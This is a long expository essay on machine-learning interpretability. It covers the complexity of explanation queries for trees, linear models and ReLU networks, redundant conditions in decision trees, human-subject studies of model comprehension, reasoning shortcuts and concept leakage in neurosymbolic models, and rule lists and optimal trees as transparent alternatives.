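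A problem is "easy" if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still.

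The loan neuron with weights of 2.3 for income, 1.9 for the repayment record and 2.6 for savings shows why two of these questions are easy to answer for linear models. An applicant who meets all three conditions scores 6.8, above the threshold of 3.1. To find the smallest change that reverses her approval, a computer removes the largest weights first. She still gets the loan without savings, with a score of 4.2, but losing income as well lowers her score to 1.9, so reversing the approval takes two changes. A computer can also find the smallest set of conditions that guarantees approval by adding the largest weights first. Savings alone give only 2.6, so the set it finds is savings and income, which total 4.9.

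In a decision tree, a computer can find the smallest change that flips the label by working up from the leaves and recording the fewest feature changes needed at each test. This method doesn't work in a neural network, because the features interact through hidden neurons. Barceló and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can imitate any circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, which makes questions about them as hard as questions about arbitrary logical formulas.

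So all four questions are harder to answer for ReLU networks than for trees, but neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. Barceló and colleagues also find that the smallest change is harder to compute for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. That result depends on an unproven assumption and covers only networks whose weights have limited precision.

These results also mean that there is probably no program that can quickly turn every ReLU network into an equivalent decision tree or diagram of this kind. With such a program, a computer could find the smallest change for any network by converting the network and then solving the easy problem, which would be a fast method for an NP-complete problem. A slower program might exist, but the tree it built could be enormous, and even "easy" questions about an enormous tree can take a long time. The results for trees also do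 not cover the oblique trees that exact conversions produce.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, add questions about a whole model, and the order of the models changes. One of their questions asks for the smallest set of features that settles the decision:

| The features settle the decision for | Trees and diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
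| one given case | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| every possible case | easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A single case can have an enormous number of smallest sets of features, and in a tree the hard part is searching through the candidates. Bassan and colleagues prove that the model as a whole has only one minimal set, which contains every feature that ever affects its output. In a tree, a computer can find this set by comparing pairs of leaves.

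Even in a linear model, it can be hard to tell whether a feature ever affects the outcome. Suppose a bank gives 6, 10, 14 and 22 points for four conditions and 1 point for a fifth, and approves anyone with at least 17 points. The fifth condition decides the outcome only for an applicant who has exactly 16 points from the others, which is possible because 6 + 10 = 16. If the bank raises the threshold to 19, the fifth condition never matters, because no combination of the other four gives exactly 18 points, but its weight is still 1. With four other conditions there are 16 combinations to check, and each further condition doubles that number.

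By this measure, working out which features a model uses is as hard for a linear model as for a deep network. This does not mean the two are equally opaque to people. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive, and their results concern the worst case as models grow. For a linear model with ten features, a computer can check every combination in an instant. Two later papers, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025), extend the approach to other kinds of model.

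A computer can easily answer questions about a model that a person cannot, as with the million-leaf tree. A person can also easily understand a model from a class for which such questions are hard for a computer in general. The ten-neuron parity network belongs to that class, but one sentence explains it completely.

### Redundant conditions in decision trees

Even a small tree can produce explanations that are longer than necessary. The usual explanation for a tree's decision is the path the case follows, but some conditions on that path may make no difference. In the two-of-three loan tree, one path leads to refusal for applicants with no steady income, a clean record and no savings. Lacking both steady income and savings is enough for a refusal, so the clean record is redundant. An applicant who received the whole path as an explanation might think her clean record had counted against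 her. Four of the tree's six paths contain a redundant condition.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found the same problem in many published trees, including optimal sparse trees, which algorithms construct to be as accurate and as small as possible. In their examples from earlier papers, 55% to 75% of the paths had redundant conditions, and up to 60% of the features in such a path were redundant. One path tested five features although two of them guaranteed the result. For some trees they trained on more complex datasets, redundant features outnumbered necessary ones by more than seven to one. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports a redundant condition in a textbook tree with only three paths.

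Better training cannot always prevent a decision tree from having paths that are longer than necessary. Any tree that correctly computes "at least one of ten inputs is yes" must have a path with nine noes followed by a yes, even though that yes alone is enough to determine the answer. Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs, so there is no limit to how many times longer than necessary a path can be.

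A computer can remove the redundancy quickly. It drops one condition from the path and checks whether the remaining ones still rule out every leaf with a different label. If they don't, it puts the condition back. It then moves on to the next condition.

The result has no unnecessary conditions, but it may not be the shortest explanation. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both income and savings. For an applicant with all three, the computer might drop the guarantor first and end up with income and savings, even though the guarantor alone is enough. Removing redundant conditions is easy, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete.

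Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". Their evidence doesn't support this if interpretability means being able to follow the model. A loan officer can follow a path with redundant conditions to the right answer without knowing which conditions are redundant. The redundancy matters more to someone who reads the path as a list of reasons. Izza and colleagues warn that extra conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter, but they measured the length of explanations. It would take experiments with readers to find out how much shorter explanations help.

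## Whether people understand symbolic models and what the symbols mean

People may be unable to use even a small symbolic model, and its symbols may not mean what their names suggest. Experiments can show whether people can use a model, but researchers first have to decide what people should be able to do with it.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things that people mean when they call a model transparent:

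- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the whole model and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the learning algorithm behaves, for instance because they can prove that training converges to a single solution.

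The two-of-three loan tree is both simulatable and decomposable. A tree with thousands of plain questions about applicants would still be decomposable, but nobody could work through all of it. A formula with three inputs called "variable 17", "variable 40" and "variable 52" would be easy to simulate but not decomposable. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning algorithm, so even an unreadable model can have it. For example, one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, even if the model has a million weights.

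Later authors use the last term differently. *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a user's ability to follow how a model gets from input to output, and treats it as the lowest of three levels, with simulatability at the top. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process is fully open to scrutiny, which seems to include any neural network with published weights.

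Lipton's main objection is that no type of model is inherently transparent. The "reasonable time" allowed for working through a model is vague, but human abilities are so limited that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list takes too long by any sensible standard. Such a model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with ten hidden neurons can compute the same parity function as a tree with 1,024 leaves.

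Decomposable models can mislead too. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. "Vaccination" means the same thing in both versions, but a reader who took its weight as the effect of the vaccine could get even the direction of that effect wrong.

Researchers often assume that a model is simulatable because it is small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, relies on limiting the depth of its decision trees. Researchers can instead ask people to simulate the model, but *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring the result. That study used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

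Marking people's predictions of an AI's output as right or wrong works poorly when there are many possible outputs. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict which of 36 squares an AI would choose in a four-in-a-row game. Someone who picks the AI's second choice has probably understood more than someone who picks the square it scored lowest, but both would be marked wrong. They therefore give partial credit based on how the AI scored the squares.

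### A clear model and its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people, none of them specialists, estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a readable linear model. Some people saw a version with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a constant, and others saw a version with eight. Within each group, some saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everyone got the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

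In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model's weights made the best guesses, so that model was the easiest to simulate. Those who saw all eight weights made worse guesses than people who saw no weights.

Being able to simulate the model did not help people decide when to rely on it. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature one, although both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction for it was far too high because the model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, however few bedrooms there are. People who had seen the weights corrected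 this mistake less than people who had not.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they saw a model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Nobody had to guess the model's prediction | Corrected less |
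| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because a short warning about the layout removed the difference.

The researchers themselves found the weights very useful. They chose the unusual apartments after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The same model therefore helped experts who were looking for faults but hindered laypeople who were judging one apartment at a time. It would meet the fourth condition for a solution, that intended readers can use the model for a stated task, only for the experts.

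The experiments covered only one linear model in one domain, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that trees or rule lists might give different results. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes some earlier tests of those forms. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared several ways of presenting a classifier and found that people were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared ordered rule lists with sets of rules that can be read in any order. People who saw the unordered rules were three times more accurate when describing what belonged to a class. Rules seem to be harder to understand when each one depends on all the rules above it.

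### Learning from a learned program

In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues unexpectedly found that people with the clear two-feature model estimated prices close to the model's predictions before seeing them. These people had probably learned the weights from earlier examples and begun to use them.

Muggleton and colleagues make this kind of learning the test of comprehensibility. They define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the program briefly. They also adopt a standard that Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A learning system is "ultra-strong" if

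accuracy after reading the learned program > accuracy after studying the training examples

Their main experiment used Metagol, a system that learns logic programs from examples. They invented a chemistry problem in which students had to work out from a few positive and negative examples which pairs of substances reacted in a certain way. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. Of the 22 who first tried to find the rule themselves, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases before reading Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards.

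Practice could explain part of this gain, because these students took similar tests twice. But a second group of 21 students, who read the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33. This was not statistically significantly different from 5.24, so most of the gain probably came from the rules. The starting score was very low, though. Five of the seven questions had yes/no answers, so random guessing would earn an average of 2.5 points on those alone. Many students had presumably given up or were using a wrong rule.

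The experiment shows that a learned program can teach people something they could not find out for themselves. But the program consisted of a few short rules, and its readers had training in logic.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that a program's length is a poor predictor of how hard it is to understand. Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students four programs that defined family relations without naming them. Students answered seven questions about each program and tried to name the relation it defined. Some versions included a helper rule for "parent", which made the longest program much shorter.

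| Relation | Rules without helper | Rules with helper | Average score out of 7 | Students who named it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 32 |

"Ancestor" was the hardest program, although it has only four rules. It defines an ancestor recursively, as a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so a reader has to go back to the start of the definition for every generation. "Great-grandparent" has eight rules in its longer version, but they are all variations on one pattern. A limit on the number of rules would not have excluded the hardest program. However, everyone saw the programs in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the scores.

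Learned explanations can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) studied people learning simple games and proposed that an explanation does harm when the learned theory is complex and hard to carry out in one's head. A later study in the series, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), describes both beneficial and harmful effects on game learning. It also found that people understood more when they learned simple concepts before complex ones.

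In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether language models could turn learned logic programs into useful lessons. The programs contained a strategy for finding the one faulty gate in a circuit by choosing the test that splits the suspected gates most evenly. With four suspected gates, a two-two split always leaves two, but a one-three split may leave three. The language models turned the programs into plain English, and people then tried the strategy on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists.

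Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 had no explanation, 62 had one written by language models, and 42 had a short one written by an expert. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done best at the start. On the circuit problems, those with the expert's explanation scored about one standard deviation higher than both other groups, while the machine-written explanations made no difference. This result came from one of several subgroup comparisons, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

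Language models had also rated the explanations beforehand, scoring the machine-written ones above the hand-written templates from earlier studies. These ratings did not predict what people learned. Ai and colleagues think the machine-written explanations were too long for the task, whereas the expert gave little more than the decision rule.

### Rules without reasons

A person can follow a rule correctly without knowing the reason for it. MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred hand-written rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It was transparent by most definitions, because a doctor could ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the relevant rules.

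William Clancey tried to use these rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he explained why tracing them was not enough. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The program did not contain the reason, which is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. A student could apply the rule perfectly without knowing when to break it. A doctor who knows the reason might accept stained teeth if no other drug would save the child.

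Other knowledge was hidden in the order of the conditions. One rule about meningitis checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The person who wrote the rule knew the reason for this order, but a reader saw only two conditions in a row. According to Muggleton and colleagues, Clancey doubted that a uniform set of if-then rules was adequate when people other than the original author had to modify or teach them.

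A reader could ask the people who wrote MYCIN's rules for their reasons, but there may be no one who knows why a learned rule holds. Lipton describes a pneumonia model, from work by Caruana and colleagues (2015), that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively and more of them survived. The rule "asthma lowers the risk" would be short and accurate, and "asthma" would have its ordinary meaning. But if a hospital used the rule to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had made the rule true.

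A doctor who read the rule would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong, which is a strong argument for readable models. But she would need her own medical knowledge to work out what was wrong. A symbolic equivalent of a network has the same limitation, since it can reproduce everything the network does without containing the reasons for the patterns in the data.

### Replacing the names

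Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. Someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND can easily come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone is still convinced.

The same test works on symbolic models. With arbitrary names, the loan rule becomes "p if at least two of q1, q2 and q3". A reader can still tell that any two of the three conditions are enough, but not that the rule is about lending. That information came from the column headings, which are reliable if the bank recorded the data properly.

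If letters replace the names in the rule "if the animal has a wolf's muzzle, it is a wolf", it becomes "p if q", which shows only that one detector decides the answer. If the detector actually responds to snow, only its name suggested that it responds to a muzzle. Bennetot and colleagues define an explanation as "objective" if it contains symbols or relationships, so the false explanation about the muzzle counts as objective.

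The family-relations experiment included something close to McDermott's test. Some students saw programs that used "father" and "mother", while others saw the same programs with "q1" and "q2" instead, and with letter strings in place of people's names. Muggleton and colleagues report that the meaningful names made the programs easier to understand. Most students given the arbitrary names still recognised family relations, although some answers were more abstract, such as "X and Y are connected via an internode".

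The structure alone could not establish the meaning it suggested. The chemistry problem in the other experiment had the same structure as "grandparent" but used different names. Its rules were as correct for the invented substances as for grandparents, so a reader who insisted that they were about families would have been wrong. What the symbols refer to depends on how someone or something connects them to the world.

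### Reasoning shortcuts

Neurosymbolic systems join a neural network to symbolic rules. In many of them, the network connects symbols to objects by turning an image into symbols, and the rules calculate the answer from those symbols. The training data often contain only the correct final answers, without labels showing which symbol belongs to which object.

A network can get every answer right while using the wrong symbols. Marconato and colleagues called this a reasoning shortcut in their 2023 work on learning a series of tasks. Zhang and Sheng placed that work in their lowest category for explainability. Marconato, Teso, Vergari and Passerini analysed the problem more generally in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023).

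Suppose a network looks at two handwritten digits, one at a time, and a fixed rule adds the numbers it reports. The training labels give only the sums. The training data contain many pictures, but only three combinations: 1 and 1, 1 and 2, and 3 and 5. Here is what happens if the network confuses 3 with 5:

| Digits in the pictures | Correct sum | Network that swaps 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
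| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 3 and 1 (not in training) | 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 3 and 3 (not in training) | 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

The network gets every sum in the training data right. It would also score 100% on a test set of new pictures with the same three combinations. The addition rule is correct, and a reader can follow every step from symbols to sum. But the explanation for the third row is false, because the network misread both digits.

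In slightly simplified notation, let g be the true digits in a case, K the rule, and α the reading that turns true digits into symbols. A reading fits the training data if

K(α(g)) = K(g) for every g in the training data

and any reading that meets this requirement without being correct is a shortcut. In the example, the first two combinations force the network to read 1 and 2 correctly. For the remaining pair, any two digits that add up to 8 will do. There are nine such readings, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, and only one is right.

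Researchers have proposed several remedies. Each rules out some of the nine:

| What the developer adds | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| A second network that must redraw each picture from its symbol | 4 |
| The product of each pair as a second label | 2 |
| The combination 3 and 1 in the training data | 1 |
| Labels on pictures of the digit 3 | 1 |

Redrawing helps because two different digits can no longer share a symbol. If the network reported both a 3 and a 1 as "1", the second network could not determine which digit to draw. This excludes five readings but not the swap, because the second network can learn to draw a 3 whenever it receives "5". The product rules out 0 and 8, but it also fails to exclude the swap, since 3 × 5 and 5 × 3 are both 15.

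Training on all one hundred combinations would also solve this example if the network reads each picture separately. A pair of 3s has to add up to 6, so the network must label each one "3", and the same argument works for every other digit. A network that processes both pictures together could still get the right totals from the wrong digits. For example, it could label a 3 and a 5 as "8" and "0", and do the same kind of thing for other pairs. Making the network process each picture separately therefore also helps, but only in combination with the right data.

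Such remedies are harder to apply outside arithmetic. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network can confuse the two and still stop every time. If someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights, the vehicle could fail to stop for a pedestrian. More recordings of ordinary traffic might never reveal the confusion, because both symbols lead to the same action.

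Labelling the concepts directly is the most dependable remedy, but somebody has to label pedestrians, red lights and everything else in the rules. COOL, the 2023 method for learning a series of tasks, uses a small number of labels and is designed to preserve the concepts as the network learns new tasks. Labels also help only if the network learns to recognise the right object from them. If every picture labelled "wolf's muzzle" contains snow, the network could learn to detect snow instead.

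BEARS (2024), a later method also by Marconato and colleagues, aims to flag when a system may be using a shortcut. It trains several networks that give the right answers but disagree about the concepts as much as possible. In the digit example, one network might label a picture "3" and another "5", so the combined system would have low confidence in both symbols. This doesn't remove the shortcut, but it gives users some warning and shows developers which pictures to label first.

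### Concept leakage

A symbol can also match its label but carry extra information. This can happen in a concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described in 2020. A network first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a simpler model then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The image is supposed to affect the answer only through the concepts, so a reader should be able to see which ones produced it.

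The difficulty is that the network usually reports each concept as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a bank's network reads scanned applications and reports a score for "savings", where anything above 0.5 means yes. The bank trains the whole system to predict who will repay, and repayment also happens to depend on whether the applicant lives in the north of the city. The network could produce these scores:

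| Applicant | Savings | Lives in the north | "Savings" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0.6 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.4 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.1 |

Checking whether the score is above 0.5 identifies savings with 100% accuracy. But all four scores are different, so the final model can also use them to recover where each applicant lives. If it approves only applicants with scores above 0.75, it accepts applicant 1 and refuses applicant 2, although both have savings. The bank's explanation would mention only savings, even though the address decided the case.

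Researchers use the term leakage for concept scores that carry information beyond their stated meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even from scores for only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They tested the model on digits that were neither. It still did better than chance, which it could not have done if the scores had carried only their stated meaning.

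Leakage also interferes with people's ability to improve an answer by correcting a wrong concept, one of the main attractions of these models. Suppose a loan officer sees the score of 0.6 for applicant 2, checks that she does have savings, and sets the score to 1. The system now approves her. Her savings have not changed, but the correction has erased the information about her address.

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final model. Applicants 1 and 2 then have identical scores, which no longer carry information about the address. Rounding reduces accuracy whenever the named concepts leave out something that matters, as they do here. It also gives less protection when there are many concepts, because a network could still encode extra information in its pattern of yes and no answers.

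Bennetot and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training the two halves of their image classifier separately. One network learns to recognise named parts of objects, and a logistic regression, a simple weighted model, learns to classify objects from the true lists of parts. The researchers don't train the regression on the network's scores, so it cannot learn to use extra information hidden in them. But the network may still recognise a part from the wrong evidence. In the bank's case, a network trained only to detect savings might give higher scores to people in the north because more of them have savings.

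Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) instead give the final model some extra unnamed values alongside the named concepts. These values can carry the information the concepts leave out, so the network is less likely to encode that information in the concepts themselves. This can recover accuracy, and it makes the concept "savings" more likely to represent only savings. But nobody knows what the unnamed values mean, so part of the model is opaque again.

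## Symbolic systems that work without a neural network

The fifth premise is that researchers can obtain symbolic equivalents of deep networks. They could start from a trained network or build a readable model of the same task without one. Definition 4 in Guidotti and colleagues requires the second approach. Success with that approach can show that a task doesn't need a deep network, but not that any particular network has a readable equivalent.

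### Cellular automata with rules from a theory

*Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim for such a system, that its "explicitly explainable AI" solves the black box problem. The system consists of deterministic cellular automata, which are grids of sites whose states update simultaneously at each step according to fixed if-then rules.

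A cellular automaton has five parts: a grid of cells, a finite list of states, a starting pattern, a neighbourhood (the nearby cells that can affect a given cell), and a rule for each cell's next state. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Kalmykov and Kalmykov took a program for this game and replaced its rules with rules for species that compete for the same resources. Each cell holds at most one individual, which lives for one step and never moves. A species spreads by reproducing into neighbouring cells.

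Here is a toy version with one plant species on a row of seven sites:

```
          Sites recover at once     Sites need an extra step
Start     . . . O . . .             . . . O . . .
Step 1    . . O . O . .             . . O x O . .
Step 2    . O . O . O .             . O x . x O .
Step 3    O . O . O . O             O x . . . x O
Step 4    . O . O . O .             x . . . . . x
Step 5    O . O . O . O             . . . . . . .
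```

An O is a plant, a dot is a free site and an x is an exhausted one. Every plant dies after one step, and a free site gets a plant if there was one next to it. On the left, a site is free as soon as its plant dies, and the population survives indefinitely. On the right, the site stays exhausted for one step first, and the population dies out. Kalmykov and Kalmykov report that a longer recovery time for resources also leads to extinction in their own model.

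A reader can give the exact reason for the state of any site at any step. But extinction isn't written into the rules, and the only obvious way to discover it is to run them. That is easy with seven sites, but a 100 by 100 grid needs two million updates for 200 steps, too many to work through by hand.

Kalmykov and Kalmykov have also used their automata to reproduce population growth curves and to find conditions under which species with identical needs can coexist indefinitely. They rejected the limiting similarity hypothesis, which is that species cannot coexist if they are too alike. All these models simulate idealised ecosystems, so they show what follows from their assumptions. The paper doesn't compare an automaton with a neural network on any task.

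It names four barriers that have held back symbolic AI since the 1970s, and proposes an answer to each:

| Barrier | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Most mathematical methods do not track how the parts of a system interact | Cellular automata, which do so site by site |
| The terms of natural language are vague and ambiguous | Terms with strict definitions inside a formal theory |
| There is no general ontology, or agreed set of basic concepts | A general theory of living systems as the foundation |
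| The number of options to search through explodes | Local rules that lead straight to an outcome |

Kalmykov and Kalmykov say at the start that they have overcome all four barriers, but their conclusion lists a universal ontology among the things researchers still have to create. The answer to the fourth barrier also works only for running a model forward. Finding the starting pattern that leaves the most plants after five steps may require comparing 128 patterns for seven sites, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

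The larger difficulty is that people have to supply the theory. Definition 4 starts from a dataset, whereas here the rules come from axioms that an expert wrote down. A procedure that always returned the same automaton would technically satisfy the definition, but only in the way that the "always legitimate" fraud predictor does. Nobody has axioms from which to derive that an X-ray shows a tumour or that a customer will repay a loan, and these are the tasks people use machine learning for. The automata may be a good way to make an existing theory transparent, but they do not solve the transparent box problem for tasks that have no such theory.

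Other methods need less than a full theory. Sepioło and Ligęza (2025), in *Symbolic vs Black-Box Explanations*, used grammatical evolution. In this method, a person writes a grammar of permitted formulas, and a program repeatedly varies the formulas and selects those that better fit the data. One task was to predict how many real solutions the equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has. Their program found the textbook expression b² − 4ac and classified every case correctly, while a random forest (many decision trees that vote) got 4–5% wrong near the boundary. But the grammar contained little more than the formula needs, and the examples included the value of b² − 4ac.

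Their second task was to identify three species of iris. The program reached 96% accuracy using a hand-made variable, the ratio of petal area to sepal area. Its rules assign ratios up to 0.2 to the first species, 0.22 to 0.43 to the second, and 0.43 or more to the third. A reader can see that these rules assign a flower with a ratio of 0.21 to no species and one with exactly 0.43 to two, flaws that would be much harder to find in a network's weights.

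### Rule lists, trees and additive models learned from data

Learners that start from data alone fit Definition 4 better. Rudin's main example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

```
if aged 18–20 and male,                      predict arrest
else if aged 21–23 with 2–3 past offences,   predict arrest
else if more than 3 past offences,           predict arrest
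else                                         predict no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS learned this list from records in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. It can rule out large groups of lists without checking each one, so it proved in less than a minute that no other list had a lower value.

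On the same data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of entries, as Rudin supposes, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

COMPAS isn't a deep network, so the example is only limited evidence against deep networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret the model if the company published it. The rule list shows that courts don't need a secret model to get this level of accuracy.

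Decision trees are the other standard choice. Ordinary tree learners are greedy, meaning that they pick the test that helps most right now, then the next, and never reconsider. Suppose a warning light should come on when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Testing either switch alone leaves one "yes" and one "no" on each side, so a greedy learner sees no benefit in any first test. A learner that considers whole trees can find the right one. Let T(D, d) be the fewest mistakes that any tree of depth d makes on the dataset D:

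```
T(D, 0) = the number of yes cases or of no cases in D, whichever is smaller
T(D, d) = the minimum, over all tests f, of
          T(cases where f holds, d − 1) + T(cases where f fails, d − 1)
```

For the warning light, T is 2 at depths 0 and 1, and 0 at depth 2. The search solves the two sides of a test separately, which makes it much faster than listing every tree.

*Transparent AI by Design* (Demirović, 2025) proposes this kind of search as a general method. Users specify what they count as understandable, such as a tree of depth four or less, and an algorithm finds the best model that qualifies. If they don't like the result, they change the specification and search again. In one example, researchers wanted to predict whether a mutation in a human protein promotes cancer. They had trained a boosted ensemble, a large set of trees in which each corrects the errors of earlier ones, and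 had rejected single trees because a greedy learner produced poor ones. An optimal tree with only three tests matched the ensemble's F1 score of about 93%. In this case, the apparent loss of accuracy from using a single tree was due to the greedy algorithm.

Even when the best tree isn't good enough, the user learns that no other tree of that size with those tests fits the training data better. When a greedy learner fails, a better tree may still exist. Demirović applies the same idea to controllers, such as small trees that balance a pole on a cart.

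The guarantee covers only what the user specified. A small tree can still make mistakes on new cases, and Demirović acknowledges that a much larger greedy tree is sometimes more accurate than a small optimal one. Greedy learners may also catch up when there is plenty of data. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) cites a 1995 finding that greedy trees come closer to the true tree as the number of noise-free examples grows. Depth is also only a proxy for how easy a tree is to understand, and Demirović notes that there is little research on what makes trees interpretable in particular applications.

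An additive model uses a separate curve to score each feature, then adds up the scores. A bank might award 2 points for a steady income and between −1 and 3 points for savings, depending on the amount, and approve anyone with at least 4. The reader can study each curve separately. Such a model won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches on that data.

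However, no purely additive model can reproduce the warning light's behavior. The scores for "both on" and "both off" have the same sum as the scores for the two mixed cases, so they can't both fall below a threshold that both mixed cases reach. Developers can solve this by adding terms for pairs of features, but that gives people more to read.

### Whether transparency costs accuracy

Many researchers assume that readable models are less accurate. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes a general trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Rudin calls the belief in a necessary trade-off a myth, and points out that a well-known chart of it, from DARPA's 2016 call for explainable AI, was not based on data.

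Her own claim is limited to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences. After some preparation of such data, she says, there is often no significant difference in performance between simple and complex models. She also argues that readable models help people to improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and correcting the data led to much larger gains.

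Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they say there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. Both claims can hold if a model can be interpretable without being tiny. But a person who has to work through a model by hand needs a small one, so making a model transparent to that person usually reduces its accuracy.

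### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin explains the success of simple models with the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. For example, if loan repayment depends partly on luck, perhaps no model can predict it with more than 75% accuracy, and very different models may all reach 74%. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read.

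Whether a set of accurate models includes a simple one depends on how varied the models are, as well as how many there are. For the parity function of ten binary inputs, with all 1,024 combinations in the data and no noise, more than 10²³ functions get at most 1% of the combinations wrong. Because these functions are all nearly the same, none of them can be represented by a small decision tree. Any leaf that covers more than one combination gets about half of them wrong, so a tree with at most ten mistakes needs over a thousand leaves.

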